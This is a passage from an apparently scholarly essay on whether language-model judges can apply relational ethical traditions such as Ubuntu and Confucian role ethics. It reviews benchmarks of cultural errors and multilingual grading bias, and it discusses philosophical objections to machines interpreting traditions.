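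This would be a warning sign that is easy to check, but not proof, because the measure depends on wording. A good Ubuntu verdict and a general description of Ubuntu both have to include relationships. The dilemma is also about a community, so the words typical of the topic and of the framework would overlap.

More detail in the prompt may not help. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* that richer descriptions made a model's personas less distinct from one another, both in its internal representations and in their behaviour. Describing the judge as a wise Zulu grandmother from a farming village might therefore make its verdicts more generic. But personas differ from ethical theories, and nobody seems to have tested whether longer descriptions of a theory have the same effect.

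Kucuk and Kocyigit (2023) took a different approach in *Western, Religious or Spiritual*, separating a tradition's name from its content. They gave models everyday dilemmas and asked them to choose from principles labelled Western, Abrahamic, or spiritual and mystical. In other versions, they replaced the labels with numbers or put principles under the wrong labels. On average, the models chose Western principles about 75% of the time. GPT-3.5 had helped to write the principles, and one category combined Buddhism, Hinduism, Taoism and Sufism, so the lists may have been caricatures themselves.

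A second experiment, by Kucuk and Kocyigit, found something like a verdict flipped by rule. They asked whether immoral actions would be acceptable for particular reasons. One question was about abandoning children at hospitals out of commitment to God and other people. Two versions of GPT-3.5 were more likely to approve of an immoral action when the question presented it as religious. These models are long out of date, but anyone testing a framework prompt today should check for the same fault.

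### A test with one relationship changed

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* found that models' judgments of what was right hardly depended on whether the wrongdoer was a stranger or a relative. The study's prompts named no ethical framework. A useful next step would be to test whether naming one makes relationships affect these judgments, and in the way the tradition says they should.

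Suppose again that Onyx delivers meals, and the judge has to grade this reply: "Take the place. Give a month's notice and let somebody else do the deliveries." In one version, the meals go to neighbours who helped bring Onyx up. In the other, they go to strangers in a distant town. Both groups are the same size, have the same needs, and would be just as happy with another driver.

On Metz's theory, existing ties give Onyx some extra reason to consider the neighbours, so the reply should get a somewhat lower grade in the version with the neighbours. A utilitarian judge should give it about the same grade in both versions. A judge that interprets Ubuntu as "the group comes first" might give it the same low grade in both.

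The researcher needs to compare these grades with those the same judge gives when the prompt names no framework. If the judge gives 4 for the neighbours and 7 for the strangers when told to use Ubuntu, but 6 and 7 when no framework is named, the relationship lowers the grade by 3 points with the Ubuntu prompt and by 1 without it. Naming Ubuntu therefore accounts for 2 of the 3 points.

Similar pairs would suit the other traditions:

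| Tradition | Reply to grade | Relationship that changes | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confucian role ethics | "Leave this week." | Onyx's frail parents have an elder son at home, or have only Onyx | Lower grade if they have only Onyx |
| Care ethics | "Go. Your sister can drive the van." | The sister has offered, or isn't free to refuse | Lower grade if she isn't free to refuse |
| Anishnaabe thought, following Reo | "Accept the offer today." | Onyx has already talked to the council, or hasn't | Lower grade if Onyx hasn't |

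These pairs are less selective than the one about the neighbours, because a utilitarian would also care about frail parents and an unwilling sister. The grade should fall more under the named tradition than under a utilitarian prompt. Each pair also needs a control in which only an irrelevant detail changes, such as the colour of the van. If that detail changes the grade as much as the relationship does, the judge is merely unstable.

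To stop the judge from rewarding vocabulary, the researcher would remove the tradition's name and stock words from the replies. For example, they would replace "the community" with "the people who eat the meals" and delete "harmony". Words that describe facts or actions should stay, since a reply that recommends a rite for the ancestors has to mention the ancestors. The researcher should also remove the same terms from the judge's written reasons before anyone assesses them, because a reader who sees "Ubuntu" may assume that the reasoning fits.

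The wording of a prompt can also change a model's answers. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated an earlier study in which GPT-4o gave few utilitarian answers to the trolley problem, where someone can save several people by diverting a trolley towards one. The earlier prompt asked "Should I...?", and GPT-4o often refused to answer. When Himmelreich used other wordings, such as "Is it morally permissible...?", all four models he tested gave mostly utilitarian answers. A single framework prompt could mislead in the same way, so the test needs several with different wordings.

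Some of these prompts should follow Kucuk and Kocyigit in separating names from content. One prompt could describe Metz's theory in full but call it "Framework 3". If the grades change correctly with this description but not with the word "Ubuntu", the judge can apply the theory but doesn't connect it with the name. Another prompt could put the same description under the heading "Confucianism". If the judge then writes about filial duty, it is following the label rather than the description.

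The researcher should also decide beforehand how large a change has to be to count, as Xu and Sun did when they set a minimum of half a point on their rubric. Otherwise the researcher would be tempted to treat any small change in the right direction as a success.

A judge could still pass many of these pairs with the crude rule that closer people always matter more. The test therefore needs some cases where the closer person should not take priority, such as the father who wants Onyx's wages for his gambling debts. It should also include cases on which scholars disagree, such as Etieyibo and Metz's argument about the farming tool and the son's shoes. For those cases, no single change in the grade is correct, and the judge should get credit for explaining the disagreement.

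Somebody has to write down the expected results before the test begins. A philosopher could derive some of them from Metz's books. But an outsider who has read Reo's article can't decide alone how much it matters to an Anishnaabe nation that Onyx hasn't told the council.

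## Where model judges and cultural insiders disagree

In several recent studies, people from particular cultures and model judges marked the same texts. These studies show how a model grades, whereas a survey records its answers to questions about its own values. The texts are mostly stories, advice and explanations of customs, and none of the judges had to apply an ethical framework. Nobody appears to have asked Anishnaabe council members and a model judge to mark the same replies to Onyx.

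### The smell of jasmine

In a passage from *JuICE*, a benchmark of cultural errors published in May 2026, a language model writing a story set in Indonesia presents jasmine as a pleasant city smell, "typically a harbinger of peace". An Indonesian reader may think of funerals instead. According to the dataset's note on the passage, Indonesians use jasmine flowers in funeral rites, and many, especially Javanese people, take a sudden strong smell of jasmine as a sign that a spirit is present, so they find this supposedly soothing passage eerie.

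A thick error is a cultural mistake of connotation, fit or omission that an insider notices even though no checkable fact is wrong. The term comes from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who called an account of a custom "thick" if it included what the custom means to the people who practise it. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) criticise researchers for increasingly measuring such meanings with "thin metrics". A thin error is a factual mistake that anybody could find by looking it up. For example, one response in JuICE mentioned a degree in environmental science at an Indonesian university that doesn't offer one.

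The line between thick and thin isn't always sharp. JuICE counts an incomplete list of Indonesia's minority religions as a thick error of omission, although the list could be checked in an encyclopedia.

Searching the web doesn't reliably catch thick errors. The researchers had a model extract cultural claims from the responses and check them against Google results. One response correctly described *han* as a distinctly Korean concept of collective grief and sorrow, but used it for mourning at a funeral. Koreans use it for a much broader, historical feeling. In 2,122 sentences, the search supported a claim although annotators had marked the passage around it as wrong. Similarly, a judge that looked up whether Ubuntu values community would find that it does, but wouldn't learn whether a response had used the idea correctly.

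### How many errors the judges found

To build JuICE, the researchers had three models write 1,050 responses about life in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, in English and in each country's main language. They recruited 44 native speakers and assigned two to each response, who highlighted anything that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong and explained why. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did the same. The native speakers then checked one another's findings and the models', which left 7,470 passages containing errors.

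A judge's task in the test is to find those passages. *Precision* is the share of its flagged passages that are errors, and *recall* is the share of all errors that it flags. If a response contains 10 errors and a judge flags 12 passages, 6 of them correctly, its precision is 6/12, or 0.5, and its recall is 6/10, or 0.6. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is about 0.55. F1 is low when either measure is low. A judge that flagged only one of the 10 errors and nothing else would have perfect precision but an F1 of about 0.18.

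| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. It and GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage, because earlier models from the same companies had helped find the errors. The researchers therefore also counted only the errors that native speakers had found, and no judge caught more than 48% of these. Companies have since released stronger models.

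The precision figures are probably too low. When native speakers checked what Gemini 3 Pro had flagged during dataset construction, they agreed with 84–91% of it, depending on country and language. The dataset doesn't include every error, so some of the later judges' apparent false alarms were probably real errors that nobody had recorded.

The judges also missed some kinds of error much more often than others. The six best judges had a recall of 0.38 to 0.69 for factual mistakes about a culture, 0.25 to 0.55 for wrong connotations (like the jasmine), and only 0.19 to 0.31 for missing cultural context. The last result is the most worrying for anyone who wants a model to grade Onyx's replies, because the sacrifice reply's main fault under Metz's theory is also an omission.

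### Telling the judge what to look for

The researchers tried to improve Gemma 4 31B's judgments by adding definitions of the error types and annotated examples of each to its prompt. Its recall rose from 34% to 39%, with a larger gain on thick errors (6.8 points) than on thin ones (4.5 points). But its precision fell from 60% to 52%, so F1 rose only from 0.431 to 0.441, which is less than the variation between runs with differently worded prompts.

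The same help raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall on thick cultural errors by 12 points on average, but its F1 fell slightly. The help could still be useful if a person reviews everything the judge flags, since people can dismiss a false alarm more easily than they can notice an error the judge missed. It would be less useful if the flags fed straight into a score.

When the researchers gave Gemma examples of thin errors only, its recall fell in four of the five thick categories. A developer who illustrated an Ubuntu rubric with only factual mistakes, such as a wrong translation of the proverb about persons, might similarly cause the judge to miss more errors of other kinds.

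### Errors that only one person noticed

JuICE keeps an error only if every person who checked it agreed that it was one, so a judge that misses a recorded error has missed something at least two native speakers could see. This rule also removes many reported errors. Americans agreed with only 64% of the errors that other Americans had found, and in the other settings the figure was between 72% and 87%. The native speakers agreed more often with the models' findings than with one another's, perhaps because the models mostly found obvious mistakes.

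Some of the discarded errors were surely misreadings. In other cases, one annotator may have known something the other didn't because they came from different regions, religions or generations. The annotators were also rather alike. Eight of the ten Koreans were under 25, and 13 of the 14 Bangladeshis were men. A Bangladeshi grandmother might have found errors in a story about family life that no two male students would both have noticed. The researchers acknowledge that their annotators were mostly young and university-educated, and that subtle or debatable errors may be missing.

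A test of ethical judgement built this way would have a more serious gap, because requiring two Confucians to agree before a fault counted would exclude every question on which Confucians disagree.

### Why 79% agreement can mean very little

JuICE also includes a simpler test, in which a judge says whether a single sentence contains an error. Claude Opus 4.7 was right about 85% of the sentences but found only 24% of the faulty ones. Most sentences had no errors, so a judge could be right most of the time by approving nearly everything.

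The same problem affects any comparison between a judge and experts. For example, experts in Ubuntu and a model judge might each accept or reject the same 100 answers. The experts accept 80, the judge accepts 85, and they agree on 79.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts accept** | 72 | 8 |
| **Experts reject** | 13 | 7 |

Some of this agreement would happen even if the judge had never read the answers. If it accepted 85% of them at random, we would expect both sides to accept 68 answers (0.80 × 0.85 × 100) and both to reject 3 (0.20 × 0.15 × 100), so they would agree on 71. Cohen's kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most that was possible, so 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge agreed on 8 more answers than chance would give, out of a possible 29, so kappa is 8/29, or about 0.28.

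The table also shows that the judge accepted 13 of the 20 answers that the experts rejected. It would therefore be nearly useless for catching caricatures, which is presumably its purpose.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found real cases like this. They had six models judge the same answers in English and five other languages, including on whether each answer took account of cultural cues in the user's request. On requests about matters such as financial advice, Llama 3.3 70B gave the same verdict across languages about 96% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa, was only 0.09. GPT-4o mini's verdicts agreed 100% of the time because it gave every answer the same verdict.

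The six judges also disagreed with each other. On requests about violence and other overt harms, their alpha in English was 0.90 for whether an answer was a refusal and 0.03 for cultural sensitivity. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanations and found that it sometimes took "cultural sensitivity" to mean including cultural details and sometimes to mean avoiding stereotypes. It was also better at identifying appropriate content than at identifying what was missing, which fits the JuICE results. The study had no human ratings, so it can't show which judges were right.

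Chance-corrected measures can also mislead, because a low kappa can partly reflect a set of answers that are nearly all good or nearly all bad. If our experts had accepted 50 answers and the judge 51, the same 79 agreements would give a kappa of 0.58. Researchers should report both figures, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues do, and preferably the whole table.

### Fluent answers about Igbo culture

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a judge that can assess language but not culture. The Igbo are a people of southern Nigeria, and about 30 million people speak their language. Igbo speakers wrote and checked the benchmark, CAB-Igbo, which has 296 questions about food, festivals, kinship, funerals, proverbs and manners.

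Each question has a multiple-choice version whose wrong options are designed to reveal particular misunderstandings. One proverb says people should share resources by extended family first and nuclear family second. A wrong option recommends strictly equal shares for individuals, which the researchers class as a Western default. Other wrong options replace an Igbo practice with a Yoruba or Hausa custom or with a broad stereotype about Africans, or give only a shallow description.

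The last type matters for Ubuntu because philosophers also generalise about Africa. One CAB-Igbo question is why a family may bury a child without mourning rites. The answer depends on the belief in *ogbanje*, spirit children who die and return to be born again. A judge that applied Menkiti's claim about personhood, or Gyekye's explanation of Akan mourning, to an Igbo child's funeral would be wrong about the Igbo, even though it was drawing on respectable scholarship.

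The multiple-choice scores were high but misleading. On 59 of the questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right option 97.2% of the time, but only 26.0% of the explanations it gave in its own words were fully correct. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 87.0% and 2.3%. Switching from Igbo to English didn't generally help, so for most of the models the problem was missing knowledge rather than weak Igbo.

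A native-speaking linguist scored the explanations from 0 to 2 on four criteria. Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged 1,238 explanations by the other seven models, and the table compares its scores with the linguist's. Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that treats a two-point disagreement as worse than a one-point disagreement.

| Criterion | Same score | Weighted kappa | Human average | Judge average |
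|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic quality | 90.9% | 0.833 | 1.49 | 1.58 |
| Pragmatic proficiency (fit with the situation) | 22.1% | 0.261 | 0.77 | 1.56 |
| Epistemic fidelity (cultural accuracy) | 59.8% | 0.112 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Representational richness (cultural depth) | 59.9% | 0.100 | 0.05 | 0.51 |

The judge and the linguist gave the same score for epistemic fidelity about 60% of the time, which was hardly better than chance. The linguist gave almost every explanation a 0, and the judge's average was about ten times higher. The judge could rarely explain Igbo customs correctly itself, so this gap isn't surprising. It recognised good Igbo and seems to have given some credit for content that merely sounded right.

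These results call for caution, partly because Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and the Llama 3 models are old and far behind today's best. A newer judge might do much better. The study also used only one model judge. More importantly, only one person, a linguist, scored the explanations, so we can't tell whether a second Igbo expert would have agreed. For every explanation, the linguist's accuracy and depth scores were identical. Uzor and colleagues reasonably argue that an inaccurate answer can't have depth. However, a correct but very brief answer should still score higher for accuracy than for depth, so the linguist may have been applying only one criterion.

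Model judges are sometimes too generous, but they can also be harsher than cultural insiders. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers of ten African languages and a GPT-5.2 judge scored the same 100 samples of language teaching. The native speakers mostly gave higher scores than the judge, and the two differed more in Yoruba and Zulu than in languages such as Amharic. So a developer can't correct a judge just by subtracting a point from all its scores on African material.

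### How closely insiders agree with each other

Whether a kappa of 0.5 between a model judge and an expert is poor or excellent depends on how well experts agree with each other. If two experts marking independently reach 0.8, a judge at 0.5 is clearly worse than a second expert. If they reach only 0.5, the judge agrees with an expert as well as another expert would, and requiring 0.8 would mean requiring it to match one person's quirks.

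In one case in JuICE, a model meets this standard. After people had found and explained the errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted them into types such as connotation and omission. On a sample of 191, its kappa with human sorting was 0.56, close to the 0.59 between two people sorting the same errors. The same model missed more than half of the errors people had found when it had to find them itself, which suggests that a judge's main difficulty is noticing that something is wrong.

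*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports a case in which model judges fall short. People from five African communities rated how well AI-generated stories fitted their own culture, and several models rated the same stories. Agreement among the human raters, measured by an intraclass correlation where 1 is perfect, was 0.81 for Hausa, between 0.60 and 0.63 for AmaXhosa, Luo and Kikuyu, and 0.33 for Xichangana.

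Four of the judges, including GPT-5.5, correlated with the Hausa ratings at 0.67 to 0.80. The same four correlated with the AmaXhosa ratings at only 0.26 to 0.33, and no judge's correlation with those ratings was strong enough to rule out chance. The AmaXhosa raters agreed with one another moderately well, so disagreement among them is unlikely to fully explain the low correlations. The researchers also compared the judges with the raters' average, which smooths out personal quirks and is easier to match than an individual rater's scores.

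This result is the most relevant one for a judge of Ubuntu, since "ubuntu" is a Xhosa word. But it concerns stories, and the raters weren't asked to apply Ubuntu. Although chance could explain the result, that doesn't prove the judges knew nothing.

The Xichangana raters broadly agreed that the stories were culturally inadequate and differed only on finer points. Nearly all the scores were low, so these small differences dominated the agreement statistic, which was just 0.33. A researcher who saw only that figure might wrongly conclude that the community had no shared view.

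Raters may also disagree because they hold different norms. *Jury Duty* (2026) therefore compares model judges separately with two groups of human raters, one from the United States and one from mainland China. Its 626 image-prompt pairs are deliberately ambiguous, so a difference between the groups needn't mean that either is mistaken.

For Ubuntu, too, the researcher should tell the judge whose account to use, then compare its score with that of a philosopher who follows that account. Suppose a philosopher who follows Menkiti gives the sacrifice reply 8 out of 10 and one who follows Metz gives it 2. A judge that gave it 5 would match their average but differ from each of them by three points.

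### The same answer in another language

Someone testing a model's judgments by Ubuntu ethics might want to use replies in Zulu as well as English, but model judges can give the same content different grades in different languages.

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave model judges the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. On a scale from 1 to 5, average scores differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Hindi and Hebrew got some of the highest scores, and Italian, French and Spanish some of the lowest. In general, the less text a language has online, the higher the scores were. GPT-4.1 mini showed the same pattern, with gaps of about 0.6 points, and the gap for Qwen3-32B reached 1.28 points.

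A half-point difference in score can matter a lot when a system accepts every answer above a fixed cutoff. On a set about safety, one reward model accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Adjusting the scores for each language reduced such gaps by about 61% on average. The judges tended to give higher scores when they were less certain about the text, but this explained only part of the difference between languages.

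The direction of the bias depends on how researchers measure it. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between two answers to exam questions rather than score each one alone. When one answer was in English and the other wasn't, most judges favoured the English one. When both were in the same language, the judges chose correctly most often in European languages and least often in Swahili and Yoruba. The gaps were larger in the humanities and social sciences than in mathematics. The paper also cites earlier studies in which judges scoring single answers gave *lower* marks to answers in languages with less text, the opposite of what Zhou, Resck and colleagues found. The AFRILANGTUTOR judge was also stricter than native speakers, but that study didn't compare languages.

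Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, found no general preference for English. When the two answers were translations of each other, the judges mostly called a tie, and otherwise chose the Chinese one more often. But putting a pair of answers into Chinese, or a mixture of Chinese and English, changed the judges' choice in 10.7–14.4% of cases. Fu and Liu, in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models across 25 languages and found that their judgements agreed only weakly from one language to another (chance-corrected agreement of about 0.3).

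The studies agree that language affects grades but disagree on which languages benefit. A researcher can avoid part of the problem by comparing only replies in the same language. If a judge adds half a point to everything in Zulu, the order of two Zulu replies stays the same. This wouldn't help if the judge understood the Zulu replies less well. In JuICE, judges found thick errors more reliably in English responses about Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh than in responses in the local languages, although the errors in the two sets may not have been equally hard to find.

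Researchers often skip the comparison with human judgments that would reveal such problems. Doğruöz et al. (2026) examined how papers on language processing use model judges, and warn that these judges often lack adequate human validation for languages with little text.

### When an ethical verdict depends on local knowledge

These studies tested what judges know about cultures and languages. The results don't establish whether a judge can apply Metz's principle correctly to a case that includes all the relevant facts. They bear on relational judging only where the verdict depends on knowledge that the judge has to supply.

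Model judges and cultural insiders will disagree quite often, because relational theories are concerned with how people treat one another, and people express this through customs. Suppose Onyx is leaving a Javanese grandmother, and a reply suggests filling her house with the scent of jasmine on the last evening so that she will feel at peace. To her, the smell can signal a death, so it might keep her awake with worry instead. A judge that didn't know this might reward the suggestion as attentive and kind, even if its understanding of care ethics was sound.

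Confucian ritual propriety depends even more on cultural knowledge, since the same gesture can be respectful in one place and arrogant in another. Indigenous rules about who may tell a story and the Igbo proverb about sharing also depend on it. If Onyx were Igbo and won a scholarship with money to spare, a judge that defaults to Western values might mark down a reply that put school fees for Onyx's cousins before new furniture for Onyx's parents.

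Noticing other faults doesn't require local knowledge. Anyone who understands Metz's theory can see that the sacrifice reply assigns no duty to the neighbours. The JuICE results give us some reason to fear that a judge would overlook this omission, but they concern cultural context missing from stories and may not apply to a duty missing from an argument.

A researcher could separate the two kinds of failure by giving the judge each case twice. The first version would describe the grandmother only as Javanese, and the second would add that the smell of jasmine makes her think of death. If the judge approves of the jasmine in the first version but objects to it in the second, its first answer was wrong because it lacked that fact. If it approves both times, it either doesn't understand what care requires or isn't applying that understanding.

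## Whether something outside the relationships can judge them

Telling a model acting as judge what jasmine means to a Javanese grandmother fills a gap in its knowledge, but some critics of AI raise objections that no added fact would resolve. They say that a model has no part in the relationships these traditions are about, that rules can't replace judgement, and that a few companies shouldn't become the interpreters of other people's traditions.

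### Practising a tradition

Rennie Naidoo studies technology and society at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. In *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa* (2026), Naidoo considers proposals to "encode" ubuntu in AI and rejects the idea that an AI system could itself be a bearer of ubuntu. A chatbot can respond warmly to a lonely student, but Naidoo points out in an article on the technology site Stuff that it can't be vulnerable in return, forgive or be forgiven. Better African data wouldn't change this. In an adaptation for ITWeb, Naidoo writes that even a culturally adapted model can't share in a family's grief or carry responsibility in a community.

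The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Practising Ubuntu means taking part in relationships in which people recognise one another, are vulnerable to one another and answer to one another.
2. A language model can't take part in such relationships.
3. So a language model can't practise Ubuntu.

A care ethicist could argue similarly. For Noddings, a carer listens to a particular person and acts for that person's sake, but a model that grades a reply about Onyx has no contact with Onyx.

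The Confucian version concerns self-cultivation, the lifelong effort to become a better person. Wang (2026) explains in *A Confucian Critique of AI (Perpetual) Friendship* that, according to the classics, exemplary people should watch over themselves when alone, because only they can know whether their good conduct is sincere. It's hard to say what would count as sincerity in a program that outputs a score.

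### "The junzi is not a vessel"

The best-known Confucian argument against virtuous machines comes from a saying in the *Analects* that the junzi, or exemplary person, is not a vessel. A vessel, such as a cooking pot or a wine cup, has a fixed use. If an AI system only carries out what someone programmed into it, it is a vessel and can't be a junzi. Seok (2024), in *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI*, explains that many Confucian scholars consider "Confucian AI" an oxymoron for this reason.

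Ames and Rosemont's role ethics strengthens the argument. If people develop virtues such as ren by living out particular roles with particular people, a system without such relationships cannot develop them. Seok cites the philosopher Sor-hoon Tan, who sees this lack as a critical limitation of current AI.

However, Seok doesn't think Confucian AI is an oxymoron. Today's chatbots mostly treat their users as anonymous, but developers could give a system a role, such as adviser or companion, and train it to recognise the duties that come with it. Its dispositions could then develop as it dealt with people, instead of coming from a list of rules. Seok admits perfect Confucian virtue would be very hard to build, and leaves open whether a machine could have the inner dedication the tradition requires. In *Confucian Robotic Ethics*, Liu considers which moral precepts from the *Analects* developers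 could build into robots.

Whoever is right, a grader doesn't have to be a junzi. In another passage of the *Analects*, Confucius tells his student Zigong that he is a vessel and, when asked what kind, says a precious one used in sacrifices. This isn't the highest praise, but it doesn't mean Zigong is incompetent, and later tradition remembers him as a gifted diplomat. Marking replies to Onyx is clearly a fixed use, so a model could be a vessel and still do it well.

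The saying does identify a weakness in such a grader. A junzi who received a rubric that rewarded obedience would tell the researcher that the rubric was wrong. A model judge can criticise a rubric if asked, but researchers usually ask it only for a score.

### The Catholic who knew Jewish law

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined an Orthodox Jew who doesn't know his religion's law very well and asks a Catholic friend, an expert in it, what he should do. When the friend answers, both understand that he is explaining what Jewish law requires, not what he himself believes is right. Raz called such an answer a detached statement. In a more everyday example he gave, a meat eater at a dinner party warns a vegetarian friend not to eat a dish because it contains meat.

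In *Detached Statements*, McBride (2017) analyses what such statements mean. Suppose a judge says, "By Ubuntu, Onyx should talk to the neighbours first." On McBride's analysis, this means Onyx ought not to combine intending to live by Ubuntu with failing to talk to the neighbours first. Onyx can comply by talking to them first or by giving up the intention to live by Ubuntu. The statement doesn't imply that Onyx ought to talk to them regardless of what Onyx intends.

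A detached statement can therefore be true even if the speaker rejects the tradition. A judge could report that, on some accounts of African morality, remaining childless is wrong to some degree, without advising anyone to have children. Similarly, Naidoo concludes that a model can't practise Ubuntu, but it might still be able to report what Ubuntu implies.

Many of the critics never said that being outside these relationships stops a model from judging them. Naidoo objects to treating AI as a bearer of ubuntu, but accepts that developers can design systems to support communities in ways that fit ubuntu. Wang criticises chatbots that companies advertise as friends. *Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots* is about how people's moral development could suffer if robots crowded out human company. These objections could all hold even if a model graded essays on Metz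 perfectly.

Raz's examples depend on both people knowing that the statement is detached. If a website shows "Ethics: 3/10" and leaves out "by Metz's theory", readers will probably take the score as a plain claim that the reply is bad. The label also disappears when a developer trains a model on the scores. The model becomes less likely to write low-scoring replies, including for users who have no interest in Metz.

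### Could a model report the tradition correctly?

Critics who want to show that a model can't even report a tradition need further premises, probably about tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it into words:

1. In hard cases, what a tradition requires depends on tacit knowledge that its members share.
2. People acquire this knowledge only by living within the tradition.
3. A model has only read about it.
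4. So a model can't reliably report what the tradition requires in hard cases.

Each premise has some support. McBride acknowledges that working out what Jewish law requires can be difficult and may involve moral judgement. The anthropology blog CASTAC describes a grandmother who pauses before she answers a child. Her meaning depends partly on the pause, her tone and their shared history, none of which gets into a model's training data. Collins (2024) argues in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that learning from the internet isn't the same as growing up among people, which gives humans the foundations of their moral understanding. Raz's Catholic did grow up among people, though not in a Jewish community.

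Similar problems arise in physics. *Large language models and scientific discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes how gravitational-wave physicists decided to ignore a paper from the fringe of their field. They relied largely on tacit knowledge built up by talking to one another, and models don't have access to those conversations. The paper also describes "overshadowing", where models keep giving the usual answer to a familiar puzzle, because so much has been written about it, even after a small change to the puzzle makes that answer nonsensical. A judge with this fault might recommend obedience to the father who wants Onyx's wages for his gambling debts, because so many texts about Confucian sons recommend it.

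But the second premise is too strong. *Faking versus making* describes an experiment on the sociologist Harry Collins. A group of physicists sent him and a physicist about half a dozen questions on gravitational waves, which both had to answer without looking anything up. Other physicists then tried to tell from the answers which of the two was the sociologist, and failed. Collins calls this ability to talk competently about a field without practising it "interactional expertise".

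The experiment supports the outside scholar more than it supports a model, since Collins had spent years talking with these physicists, and reading alone may not be enough. The experiment also tested only whether he could answer questions, and an elder who has to settle a quarrel needs other skills too.

The third premise may not hold for long, because people can record conversations and give them to a model. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), researchers had models extract tacit knowledge from experts' conversations. This knowledge improved later answers more than what the experts had articulated themselves, and it also helped novices learn. So a model can sometimes extract what an expert can't explain. However, compared with general advice, knowledge specific to the field made answers more useful but hardly more caring. The researchers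 conclude that this knowledge was mainly practical know-how, so we can't assume that the same method would capture a grandmother's sense of when to keep quiet.

How much a model can report therefore depends on the case. Metz published his theory in books, so a model can learn what the theory implies for Onyx's neighbours. Perhaps only people who have sat through an Anishnaabe council's meetings know what the council would think of Onyx's departure, and some peoples keep part of what they know from outsiders.

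### Turning a practice into rules

The second objection is about rubrics:

1. Applying a relational tradition well takes judgement about particular people, and no list of rules can replace it.
2. A model judge applies a list of rules.
3. So a model judge can't apply a relational tradition well.

Seok gives two familiar reasons for the first premise: rules can conflict, and they can't cover every exception. Confucius's opposite advice to his students Zilu and Ran You is a good example of the second.

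In *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2024), Kush Varshney, a computer scientist at IBM Research, adds that rules are only one way to express morality. He draws on Hindu thought, which teaches morality largely through stories. Someone facing a dilemma between a father and a son can compare it with a similar one in the epics, and extend the comparison to a teacher and a student. Hindu thinkers also distinguish common duties, such as not harming living beings, from *viśeṣa-dharma*, the duties that depend on someone's position, relationships and circumstances. For example, a soldier can believe in not harming others and still kill enemy soldiers in battle.

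A story in Varshney's paper shows what a rubric can leave out. In the *Mahābhārata*, the royal instructor Droṇa refuses to teach archery to Ekalavya, a boy from a tribal people. Ekalavya makes a statue of Droṇa, practises in front of it and becomes the best archer in the world. Droṇa then asks for his right thumb as a teacher's fee, and Ekalavya cuts it off. Someone writing a rubric might draw from this the criterion "students should honour their teachers", but Varshney uses the story as a warning about knowledge that requires too great a sacrifice. A listener could keep both readings in mind, but a judge given only the criterion would praise Ekalavya and find no fault with Droṇa.

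The obvious reply is that these traditions have written rules too. The *Book of Rites* specifies how many times a minister should remonstrate before leaving. Jewish law has had courts and commentators for many centuries. More recently, in New Zealand, Peter Ellis died before the Supreme Court could hear his appeal. The court asked the lawyers whether *tikanga*, Māori law and customs, had any bearing on whether the appeal should continue. Tikanga experts discussed the question at a two-day meeting in December 2019, which lawyers for both sides could attend. Mead and Temara then put the relevant principles in writing in *Statement of Tikanga* (2020).

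The second premise is also doubtful. A rubric can include worked cases as well as criteria, and a model interprets both using knowledge that the rubric doesn't state. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in a technical sense, meaning rules that nobody wrote into them but that they represent implicitly and that affect what they do. But a model could acquire a wrong rule, such as "Confucians obey their parents."

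So this objection counts against treating a written standard as complete, but it doesn't rule out using one. The Māori experts wrote about one question in one case, for lawyers who had the chance to hear the discussion. A developer could use a rubric to grade a million replies without contacting the people who wrote it. If the rubric omitted something, as "honour your teachers" omits Droṇa's cruelty, every grade would have the same fault.

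### Companies as interpreters

The third objection concerns power:

1. A few companies' models are becoming the usual place for people to ask what a tradition teaches.
2. These companies mostly come from outside the traditions and don't answer to the people who live by them.
3. Whoever interprets a tradition for most people gains influence over what it becomes.
4. So these companies gain influence over traditions without being accountable for it.

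Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, notes that commentators already speak of "ethical colonialism" in work on AI, and that many of them look to Ubuntu for a remedy. Varshney makes the charge in detail, comparing closed-model companies to *metropoles*, the colonial powers, because the companies decide what counts as right and wrong and treat their answer as universal. He asks to whom a model is supposed to be helpful, even though "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" sound hard to oppose. He also complains that communities can't adapt the filters, sometimes including LLM judges, that check a model's outputs.

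Varshney thinks the customisation that companies offer is superficial. He compares it to Hindu reform movements that defended their religion on terms the colonisers had set. Prompting a model to use a particular ethical framework is open to the same criticism. A user can write "judge by Ubuntu", but the company's training has already shaped how the model interprets the word.

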